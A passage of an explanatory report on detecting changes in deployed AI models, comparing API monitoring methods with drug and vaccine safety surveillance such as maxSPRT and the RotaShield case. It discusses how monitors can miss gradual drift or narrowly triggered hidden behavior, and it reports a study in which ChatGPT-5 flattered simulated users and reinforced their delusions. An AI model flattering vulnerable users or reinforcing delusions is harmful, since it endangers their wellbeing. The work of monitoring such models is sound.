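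Health agencies face the same difficulty when they watch for outbreaks. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, two English services receive almost twice as many reports on weekend days as on weekdays. Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues (2017) warn in *Correcting for day of the week and public holiday effects* that ignoring such patterns can cause false alarms and delays. *Code-based Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness* explains that the US military's ESSENCE system uses a regression that treats weekends and holidays differently from the days after them. This keeps the surge of patients after a clinic reopens from being mistaken for an epidemic.

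A monitor for a chatbot could likewise compare each reply with the normal rate for that hour of the week. Collecting 10,000 replies for each of the 168 hours, to estimate each rate separately, would take ten weeks. A regression with one daily pattern and an adjustment for weekends needs much less data. Holidays are harder because each comes only once a year, and a bad update released on Valentine's Day could easily be mistaken for a seasonal effect. A control group on the old version would show whether the update or the holiday caused the change.

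### Conversations whose replies move together

Replies in the same conversation are often similar. In an extreme case, every conversation has ten replies, and the judge flags either all of them or none. If 2% of conversations are flagged, the usual CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 400 conversations, or 4,000 replies, instead of at most once per million replies on average. Each flagged conversation adds 6.9 to a sum that triggers an alarm at 13.8.

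One solution is batching, which here means giving each conversation a single score. A threshold of 11.5 then guarantees an ARL of 100,000 conversations, or a million replies. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,450 conversations. That is 14,500 replies, compared with 1,740 if replies were independent, because ten identical scores contain no more evidence than one. Keeping a separate score for each reply and raising the threshold from 13.8 to 115 would have the same effect.

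Real conversations fall between these extremes, so a company has to find the right threshold from old data. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* did this for outbreak detectors, setting each threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's own past results so that all had an alert rate of 1%. Thresholds are difficult to set this way when false alarms should be rare. If a company accepts one every 42 days, six months of records would contain only about four.

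Batching by conversation doesn't remove every kind of dependence. One person may have many similar conversations, so a randomized comparison should treat the user as the unit. Daily batches would somewhat reduce the effect of a joke prompt that spreads online, but they would delay any alarm until at least the end of the day.

### When the baseline itself moves

Some deployed systems are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A control chart with a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300 soon gave repeated false alarms, while one that always used the latest 200 steps gave few.

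Once a lasting shift has filled the whole window of a moving baseline, the new behavior becomes the baseline, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. With a one-week window, a company has one week to catch a bad update. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM with a baseline drawn from recent data has the same weakness. A sufficiently gradual change can go undetected because the baseline moves with it.

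The simulation was simple, with one underlying model and a basic memory, and the charts used coordinates calculated from the entire record, including later steps. But the dilemma also applies to a chatbot whose users gradually learn to use it differently. Garcia-Lorite and Merino define two comparisons that fit this case. Comparing the current distribution of replies with the previous period's is little affected by slow change and is useful for spotting a sudden shift after a release. Comparing it with the original distribution shows how far behavior has moved in total, but someone still has to judge how much of that movement is acceptable.

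## What can outsiders detect by sending a model test prompts?

People outside a company can't see its live traffic, but they can send a model the same test prompts every hour and compare the replies over time. Because the prompts stay the same, changes in users' questions can't explain a difference in the replies. However, these prompts can miss a shift that appears only late in long conversations. Replies to test prompts may also differ from replies to ordinary users. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own test has this limit.

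### Two dated versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March but 22.1% in June, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%. The study also measured ordinary variation in the smaller GPT-3.5. Its answers to opinion questions differed between the two versions on 27% of the questions, compared with 3% or 7% between two runs of the same version.

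One of the results shows that such a score can fall because of a change in formatting, not a loss of ability. The share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March.

OpenAI had publicly labeled both versions with dates and offered them at the same time. The study therefore shows how much an update can change a model, but it isn't evidence of undisclosed changes.

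### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for undisclosed changes that compares an API's replies with those of a trusted reference. The reference can be the same API at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model, a copy that the tester runs. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy and measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, it detected altered models, such as versions stored at lower precision, with a median probability of 77.4%.

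They then tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test, though according to the paper the company had no part in the work.

Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test caught lower-precision versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a more efficient comparison, but it requires running a genuine copy of the model locally, which rules out closed models.

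### Tracking log probabilities

Each sampled reply tells a tester little about a model's probabilities. If the chance of a certain first token rises from 60% to 62%, a tester who sees only the sampled tokens needs more than 9,000 replies from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. The same rise moves the log probability from −0.511 to −0.478, and a tester can detect this with a few requests if the value normally fluctuates by less than that difference.

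Chauvin and colleagues built a monitor on this idea. It sends the model the letter "x" and asks for one token in return. A prompt unrelated to any particular behavior can still reveal a change because most changes to a model's weights affect its answers to everything. Gao and colleagues had found, for example, that training a model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles.

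The test has four steps:

1. Send the prompt $N$ times in each of two periods and record the log probabilities. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
2. For each token $i$, compute its average log probability in the first period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
3. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|.$$

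4. Shuffle the $2N$ replies into two random groups of equal size and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as in the real data.

The last step is a permutation test, which compares the split of replies by date with random splits. If nothing has changed, the dates are irrelevant, so the real split should look like any random one. The test doesn't need a formula for how log probabilities normally fluctuate.

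For a laboratory comparison, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. Some had a little extra training, while others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The table's accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs assume one round of prompts an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

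| Method | AUC | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 0.1% or less |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 6% |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | 50% |

The margins of error for the first two AUCs overlap, so the overall advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the cost is clearly lower, by a factor of more than 2,000. That price is based on sending one request an hour, however. Each laboratory test compared 10 replies with 10 others, so collecting the second group at that rate takes 10 hours.

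### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24 hours of replies with the next 24 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Endpoints run by xAI, OpenAI and Azure had 3 of these changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, while those run by the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years.

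Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of extra training in laboratory tests, but this rule would have missed many small changes in deployed models. The paper suggests CUSUM as a possible improvement.

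The main limitation is access, because only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. A test of the first token also can't detect a change that affects only the length of replies.

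### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the replies. It relies on prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, called border inputs. If one token's score is ahead of the other's by $d$, then at temperature $T$ the model chooses it with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

Suppose a small update raises the first token's score by 0.1. The table shows how $p$ changes if the two tokens were tied before the update, and if the first was already ahead by 1.

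| Temperature | Tied before the update | Ahead by 1 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 52.5% | 73.1% to 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 73% | 99.995% to 99.998% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 99.995% | no visible change |

When two answers to a prompt are tied as the model's most likely, an update too small to notice at a temperature of 1 makes one of them disappear at a temperature of 0.01. Without a tie, the same update has no visible effect.

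The reason is that lowering the temperature affects both the signal and the noise. A small change in $d$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)/T$ times as much, and the standard deviation of a single draw is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio of one reply:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T}.$$

At a tie, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, so the ratio is $1/(2T)$, which grows without limit as the temperature $T$ falls. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $T$, so the ratio falls to zero. The paper proves a similar result for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

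Rounding and variation between server batches produce many exact ties, which should otherwise almost never occur. To find them, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* sends thousands of very short random prompts, each three times at temperature 0, and keeps those that give more than one first token. Three tries catch an even tie 75% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, this search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. With 2,000, it found one on 76%. Including models that answer only after some reasoning raised the figure to 78%.

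The monitor samples up to five border inputs 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every check. A single prompt wouldn't be enough, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, even if the model hasn't changed. The chance of all five prompts doing this in the same check is about one in a thousand.

In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. In live use, B3IT found the eight persistent changes on 53 endpoints mentioned earlier. One has a documented explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company had announced this publicly,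 but a developer who missed the announcement would have had no other warning.

The search on 131 endpoints excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so it doesn't show how common border inputs are on the most expensive models. The method also needs a low temperature, which some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, don't let developers set. Border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so the tester may have to search again after a major change.

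*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids that search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Each check takes 800 short requests, and the monitor accumulates evidence across checks through bets like those in an e-detector. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, lower precision and different serving software at the first check after the change, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

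### A change in the replies or a change in values?

None of these alarms is evidence that a model has become more flattering or less honest. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study was probably a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how far two endpoints' replies differed and how far their coding accuracy differed.

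Changing a model's instructions can also trigger an alarm, even when its weights stay the same. Miao and colleagues ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors, sending each of five prompts 50 times. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and for each of four current models, it distinguished the genuine model from 15 substitutes more than 99.5% of the time. But when they kept the same DeepSeek model and added an instruction, such as answering in lowercase, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits. The test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 31% of audits after they added a neutral system prompt or made a similarly minor change. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the tools an agent chooses, which is closer to behavior that people care about.

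These aren't false alarms for someone who wants to know about any change to the deployed system. But to find out whether the model's values have changed, the tester has to score a behavior.

### Testing a chosen behavior, with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from a score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's rating of how toxic a reply is. They send each prompt to the original model and the current one, giving scores $b_t$ and $b'_t$. A small neural network, $\phi$, learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model, and the test bets on the difference:

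$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The wealth $W_t$ starts at 1, and the test announces a change when $W_t$ reaches 20. This threshold limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ reduces the payoff of every bet, so wealth doesn't grow on average if the two models differ by no more than $\varepsilon$. Their difference is the largest gap between their average values of $\phi$ that any permitted network could produce.

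Suppose that toxic replies rise from 10% to 20%, each reply is scored as toxic or not, and the two models' scores are independent. With no tolerance, the best bet needs about 150 prompts to reach 20. A tolerance of 0.01 raises this to about 310, and a tolerance of 0.05 would usually hide the shift. The tolerance must therefore be much smaller than the shifts the tester wants to catch.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring a change they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used 0.0038, the difference that new sampling settings made to Llama 3. They then made five new versions of the model by training it further on different sets of tasks, including mathematics and writing code. Average toxicity rose, and at this tolerance the test flagged all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. In another experiment, they used no tolerance and removed the models' safety training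 to varying degrees. Within 2,000 prompts, the test flagged even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time.

The test can miss a very narrow change, such as a hidden behavior that only one phrase triggers. It also requires replies from the original model, so an outsider who starts collecting replies after a suspected change has nothing to compare them with.

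### One name, two months, opposite behavior

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large change in ChatGPT-5's behavior while its API name stayed the same. A language model played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania, and talked to ChatGPT-5 for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. A judge model then rated good behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions. Bad behavior outweighed good by roughly ten to one in August 2025, but good behavior outweighed bad in October.

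Kirgis and colleagues took the August results from those published for SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they based their own. A difference in procedure could therefore explain some of the reversal, but it is less likely to explain all of it because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months. According to OpenAI, the model name pointed to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT was using at the time. Developers could therefore know that the model might change, but not when it did or that its response to delusions would be so different.

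The study also compared the API with the ChatGPT app, where research assistants entered the messages by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and went the other way. Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but API results are clearly a poor substitute for testing the app.

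### Using the cheap test to trigger the costly one

Chauvin and colleagues suggest that an alert from log-probability tracking should trigger a more thorough investigation. This is much cheaper than running a thorough test constantly. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate of flattery from a 4% rate, a tester needs about 1,140 replies from each version. At 300 tokens per reply and GPT-4.1 prices, the new replies cost about $4, plus the cost of a judge. Running that test every hour would cost about $36,000 a year. Running it only after an alert would cost less than $5 a year, at the field study's rate of 0.86 alerts per endpoint per year.

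A false alert costs only about $4 in this example, so the tester can set a much lower threshold than the field study's and catch smaller changes. The behavioral test could be a betting test like Richter and colleagues' or a calibrated set of questions like Kaplan's. Either way, the tester should collect the baseline replies on the first day, because the old version may be unavailable by the time an alert arrives.

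The arrangement works badly for an endpoint that is never stable. In November 2025, nearly every check of one provider's Kimi K2 endpoint triggered Leshin and colleagues' monitor. Behavioral tests at fixed intervals would make more sense for an endpoint like that. Some scheduled tests are worth running on stable endpoints too, including tests in the consumer app, because a one-token API request can't reveal a change to the app's system prompt.

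## How does drug safety combine voluntary reports with automated surveillance?

Companies test new drugs and vaccines in trials before selling them, but trials can miss rare harms. If a vaccine injures one child in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 10,000 children has a 37% chance of including no injured child. Trials may also exclude the people most at risk, such as the frail (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*).

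Regulators keep monitoring a product's safety after it goes on sale. They collect spontaneous reports, in which patients, clinicians and manufacturers voluntarily describe suspected harms. Some also run active surveillance, which is the routine automated analysis of health records that exist whether or not anyone reports a harm. Regulators use both methods to look for safety signals, which are possible links between a product and a harm that deserve investigation.

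### Counting voluntary reports

A reporting database covers people who had a suspected reaction to a drug, but not people who took the same drug without trouble. Analysts therefore can't use it to calculate a risk per user. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis to check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug, compared with its share for other drugs.

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
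|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under review | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 49,800 | 50,000 |

The harm appears in 3% of reports on the drug under review and 0.4% of reports on other drugs. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

$$\frac{30/1{,}000}{200/50{,}000} = 7.5.$$

Some analysts use the ratio of the odds instead, which here is 7.7.

A large ratio can come from very few reports. Hao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, use a rule that flags a drug and a harm when the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the drug and the harm were unrelated. The rule flags the drug in the table, which has a chi-squared of about 148. But it would also flag a drug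 with only five reports, one of which names the harm. That drug's ratio is 20% divided by 0.4%, or 50, and its chi-squared is about 48.

Such flukes are inevitable in a large database. In *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Suling and Pigeot (2012) calculate that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions produce 225 million tables like the one above.

Bayesian methods reduce the problem by starting from the assumption that the ratio is probably near 1. They move away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. One simple version adds half a report to the observed count, $O$, and half to the count expected from the experience with other drugs, $E$:

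$$\text{shrunken ratio} = \frac{O + \tfrac12}{E + \tfrac12}.$$

For the drug in the table, $O$ is 30 and $E$ is 4, so the ratio shrinks only from 7.5 to 6.8. For the drug with five reports, $O$ is 1 and $E$ is 0.02, so the ratio shrinks from 50 to 2.9. The 95% interval for the shrunken ratio starts at about 4.6 for the first drug and 0.2 for the second, so only the first is clearly above 1. The information component, a standard measure, is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio of this kind. Analysts commonly flag a pair when the lower end of its interval is above zero.

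### Why report counts can mislead

Doctors and patients report only some of the reactions they see, and nobody knows what share is missing. If they reported half of everything, the ratio would still be 7.5, because every count in the table would fall by half. But people are more likely to report some harms than others. A doctor who sees a rare bowel obstruction a few days after a vaccination may well suspect the vaccine, while a heart attack in an elderly patient seldom looks like a drug reaction.

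Publicity can inflate the ratio. If news coverage brings in 30 more reports of the harm, the drug has 60 such reports out of 1,030, and the ratio rises from 7.5 to 14.6 although the drug is no more dangerous than before. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) includes this "notoriety bias" among the problems reviewers should look for. Unrelated reports can lower the ratio. If the drug attracts 1,000 extra reports of headaches instead, the harm's share of its reports falls to 1.5% and the ratio falls from 7.5 to 3.75.

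Duplicates are common because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same case. If 10 of the 30 reports are duplicates, the true ratio is only 5.1. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes vigiMatch, which looks for reports with similar patients, drugs and descriptions. This software comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains an international database of reports.

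The ratio also doesn't account for how many people took the drug. A ratio of 7.5 could come from 30 reports among 10,000 users, which is one reported case per 333 users, or from 30 reports among 10 million users, which is one per 333,000. Sales figures give a rough idea of the number of users, but they don't show how old or ill those users were, or how many would have developed the condition without the drug.

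### Testing health records every week

Health records include people who took a product and stayed well, so analysts can compare the number of cases with the number they would normally expect. The records can also reveal an increase in a common condition such as heart attack, where a doctor has little reason to blame a pill for any single case. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 over its risks to the heart, and Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, notes that some researchers believe those risks were visible up to four years earlier.

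Health records have their own gaps. Many diagnosis codes are entered for billing and may be wrong, and a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the drug. Suling and Pigeot add that insurance records typically lack information on smoking, drinking and weight, any of which can make one group of patients sicker than another regardless of the drugs they take.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is one of the largest surveillance systems for vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started it with four health care organizations in 1990, and it has routinely monitored new vaccines in near real time since 2005. Every week, each organization extracts only 5 to 10 variables, such as how many people it vaccinated and how many of them then developed each condition on a short list. Information that could identify patients stays with the organization. Davis explains that staff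 choose the conditions before automated testing begins, using trial results, published concerns and early voluntary reports, so voluntary reports help determine what the automated tests look for.

At first the team used Wald's test, which requires a guess about the size of the increase in risk, and got contradictory answers. For one vaccine, a test for a doubled risk raised an alarm, while a test for a 20% increase led to the conclusion that the risk hadn't risen. This can happen when the true increase differs from the guess. If 120 cases occur when 100 would be normal, a test for a 20% increase gives 1.9 units of evidence that the risk has risen, while a test for a doubling gives 16.8 units of evidence that it hasn't.

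The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by letting the data determine the size of the increase. If $m$ is the number of cases expected at the normal rate and $c$ is the number observed, the evidence that the product has multiplied the risk by $r$ is

$$c\ln r - (r-1)m.$$

This is largest when $r = c/m$, the increase that fits the data best. Substituting that value gives the statistic for the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT:

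$$c\ln\frac{c}{m} - (c-m).$$

The statistic is set to zero if $c$ is below $m$, because the test is meant to detect only harm. It is a version of the generalized likelihood ratio described earlier, with only one possible starting date, the product's launch, so there is no need to keep searching through old data.

Analysts recalculate the statistic with each batch of data and raise an alarm the first time it reaches a fixed critical value. For surveillance that ends once 20 cases would normally have occurred, a critical value of 3.63 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, however often analysts test the data. The table compares the number of cases needed to raise an alarm with the number needed if analysts tested the data only once.

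| Expected cases so far | Fewest cases for an alarm with maxSPRT | Observed ÷ expected | Fewest cases with a single test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 20 | 34 | 1.7 | 29 |

Repeated testing therefore requires a few extra cases. The lifetime limit on false alarms works here because the surveillance has a planned end.

Kulldorff and Silva calculated how well this plan would work. If a vaccine doubles the risk of a condition, the test has a 92% chance of raising an alarm. On average, the alarm comes after about seven expected cases, meaning the number that would normally have occurred by then. For a condition that normally affects one person in 100,000 during the period under study, seven expected cases correspond to about 700,000 vaccinations. If the vaccine raises the risk by only 50%, the chance of an alarm is 45%. Extending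 surveillance to 100 expected cases increases that chance to 98%, but the alarm then comes, on average, after about 30 expected cases.

The test can raise an alarm after a single case if the case comes early enough. Requiring at least three cases prevents false alarms after one or two, so the critical value can fall from 3.63 to 3.29 while the overall chance of a false alarm stays within 5%. The chance of detecting a doubled risk then rises to 94%, and the average alarm comes after 6.6 expected cases instead of 7.0. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six cases.

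Some delay is unavoidable because analysts who count cases for 42 days after vaccination can't complete the count for this week's patients until six weeks later. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) warns that sequential tests assume old data will stay the same, which isn't true if hospitals later add or correct diagnoses. Sequential tests are still common, however. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) describes monthly tests that compared rates of illness after vaccination with normal rates.

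### Ten alarms, one of them real

The Datalink monitored weekly data on 9.2 million people in eight health care organizations. It raised ten alarms in three years, and nine were false (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011, *Active surveillance for adverse events*). The one real alarm, for seizures after a combined childhood vaccine, led to a change in national policy.

Chance can explain only a small part of the nine false alarms. The Datalink was monitoring five vaccines for five to seven conditions each, or 25 to 35 combinations. Each combination had at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so chance would produce fewer than two on average. Yih and colleagues also found inaccurate estimates of normal rates, changes in how doctors coded illnesses, miscoded diagnoses and unsuitable comparison groups.

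As with CUSUM, the threshold doesn't protect against a wrong baseline. If a condition is 20% more common than analysts think, the statistic for a harmless vaccine would typically cross the critical value of 4.11 after about 220 expected cases in surveillance planned for 250. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) therefore combines maxSPRT with a correction for systematic errors. Analysts can estimate such errors by running the same analysis on negative controls, which are conditions that the vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause. If these also seem to become 20% more common after vaccination, the analysts have good reason to suspect their comparison.

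The Datalink team encountered an error of this kind while developing the system. In its data, an old whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had found the opposite. The health organizations had become better at recording seizures over the years, so more appeared in the records after the replacement came into use. Once the team adjusted for this trend, the data showed a lower risk for the replacement.

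Nine false alarms in three years is manageable. Davis reports that the team dismissed most of them fairly quickly, and the one real alarm probably justified the work. But the tally doesn't show how many harms the system missed, and it couldn't include conditions that weren't on the lists.

### From an alarm to a decision

Investigators rarely act on an alarm alone. Norén and colleagues describe a process with four steps, which many regulators and companies follow under various names:

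1. Detection covers many products and harms at once. Staff read individual reports and run statistical tests, and they try to miss as little as possible without creating too many false alarms.
2. In validation, an expert checks whether the harm is already known and whether the data contain duplicates or obvious errors. The expert also looks for other explanations, such as the patients' illnesses or other medicines. This should be quick, and it doesn't settle whether the product caused the harm.
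3. Prioritization determines which signals get attention first. The criteria include the strength of the evidence, the severity of the harm, whether anyone could prevent it, and how many people use the product.
4. Assessment brings together everything relevant, including reports, health records, trials and published research. Investigators judge whether the product causes the harm and how much it matters to patients and public health.

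If the assessment supports a causal link, regulators may change the label, warn doctors or withdraw the product. In an emergency, they can act sooner.

At each step, investigators drop some signals and spend more time on the rest. Suling and Pigeot warn that an early check may dismiss a real harm. Software can reduce the pressure to dismiss cases too quickly. Algarvio and colleagues report that judging whether a drug had caused a reported reaction took hours instead of days when a regional center in Porto, Portugal, used a statistical model built on experts' knowledge.

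### RotaShield: voluntary reports came first

On August 31, 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials decided to watch for the condition after launch.

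The first warning came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, the national database of voluntary reports. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004), it received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield vaccination between December 18, 1998 and June 2, 1999, compared with four involving other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the infants had become ill within a week of a dose, usually the first. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001) reports that a 19-state investigation began on May 27, after nine reports.

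By July 7, 1999, there were 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination, but the raw count was still no higher than expected. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) estimates that infants had received 1.5 million doses. At the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Only 11 of the reported cases among infants vaccinated before June fell within that week. But doctors don't report every case, so the real number could have been much higher.

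Health records added a little evidence. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, infants were 5.7 times as likely to develop the condition in the week after a dose as infants who had never had the vaccine. That figure depended on a single case, and its 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was about the same as at Kaiser.

Although none of this was conclusive, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine on July 16 because all three sources suggested the same problem. Postponement would also do little harm, since the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive within several months. Larger studies then found that the risk of intussusception was 30 to 37 times normal between the third and seventh days after the first dose, and the manufacturer recalled the vaccine in October. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine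 (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants.

Reports surged after the announcement. By the end of 1999 the database had 112 cases that had begun before August 15, and reviewers or the children's doctors had confirmed 98 of them. So the publicity mostly brought out real cases that nobody had reported earlier, and an analyst who dismissed the surge as notoriety bias would have thrown away useful information. However, confirming the illness does not prove that the vaccine caused it in every child.

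Automated surveillance might have given an earlier warning. The Datalink team later fed its old records into a weekly test, as if the data were just arriving, and detected the problem fairly easily. But the team already knew which vaccine and condition to look for.

### Seizures after a combined vaccine: records came first

Automated surveillance produced the first warning about ProQuad, Merck's combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). The FDA licensed it in September 2005. In trials, 21.5% of toddlers who received it developed a high fever, compared with 14.9% of those who received one injection for varicella and another for the other three diseases. Fever can trigger seizures in young children, so CDC and Merck set out to measure that risk after the launch.

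The Datalink detected an increase in seizures among children aged 12 to 23 months, and analysts then found that they clustered seven to ten days after vaccination. The analysts checked medical records to confirm the diagnoses and compared ProQuad with separate injections given at the same visit. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2008) reports nine fever-related seizures per 10,000 children after ProQuad and four per 10,000 after separate injections. The advisory committee discussed these results on February 27, 2008, and withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine. As with RotaShield, caution did little harm, because manufacturing problems had already made ProQuad scarce.

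Voluntary reports have no role in CDC's account of the discovery. That isn't surprising, because only a comparison of large groups could show that the combined vaccine was worse than separate injections. About one child in 25 has a fever-related seizure by the age of five, so a doctor who saw one a week after a vaccination would have little reason to suspect a difference.

The measured effect also depended on how long analysts followed the children. *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine* (Marin, Broder et al., 2010) compares the final results of the Datalink's study with those of a study by the manufacturer. In the Datalink's study, ProQuad doubled the risk of seizures between the seventh and tenth days, or one extra seizure for every 2,300 children. The manufacturer found one extra seizure for every 2,600 children between the fifth and twelfth days. But over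 the first 30 days, the manufacturer found 14 seizures per 10,000 children after ProQuad and 13 after separate injections, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The vaccine's effect lasted only a few days, so seizures with other causes diluted it over a month.

In June 2009 the committee strengthened its advice, recommending separate injections for a first dose before age four unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine.

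### A meningitis vaccine: records provided reassurance

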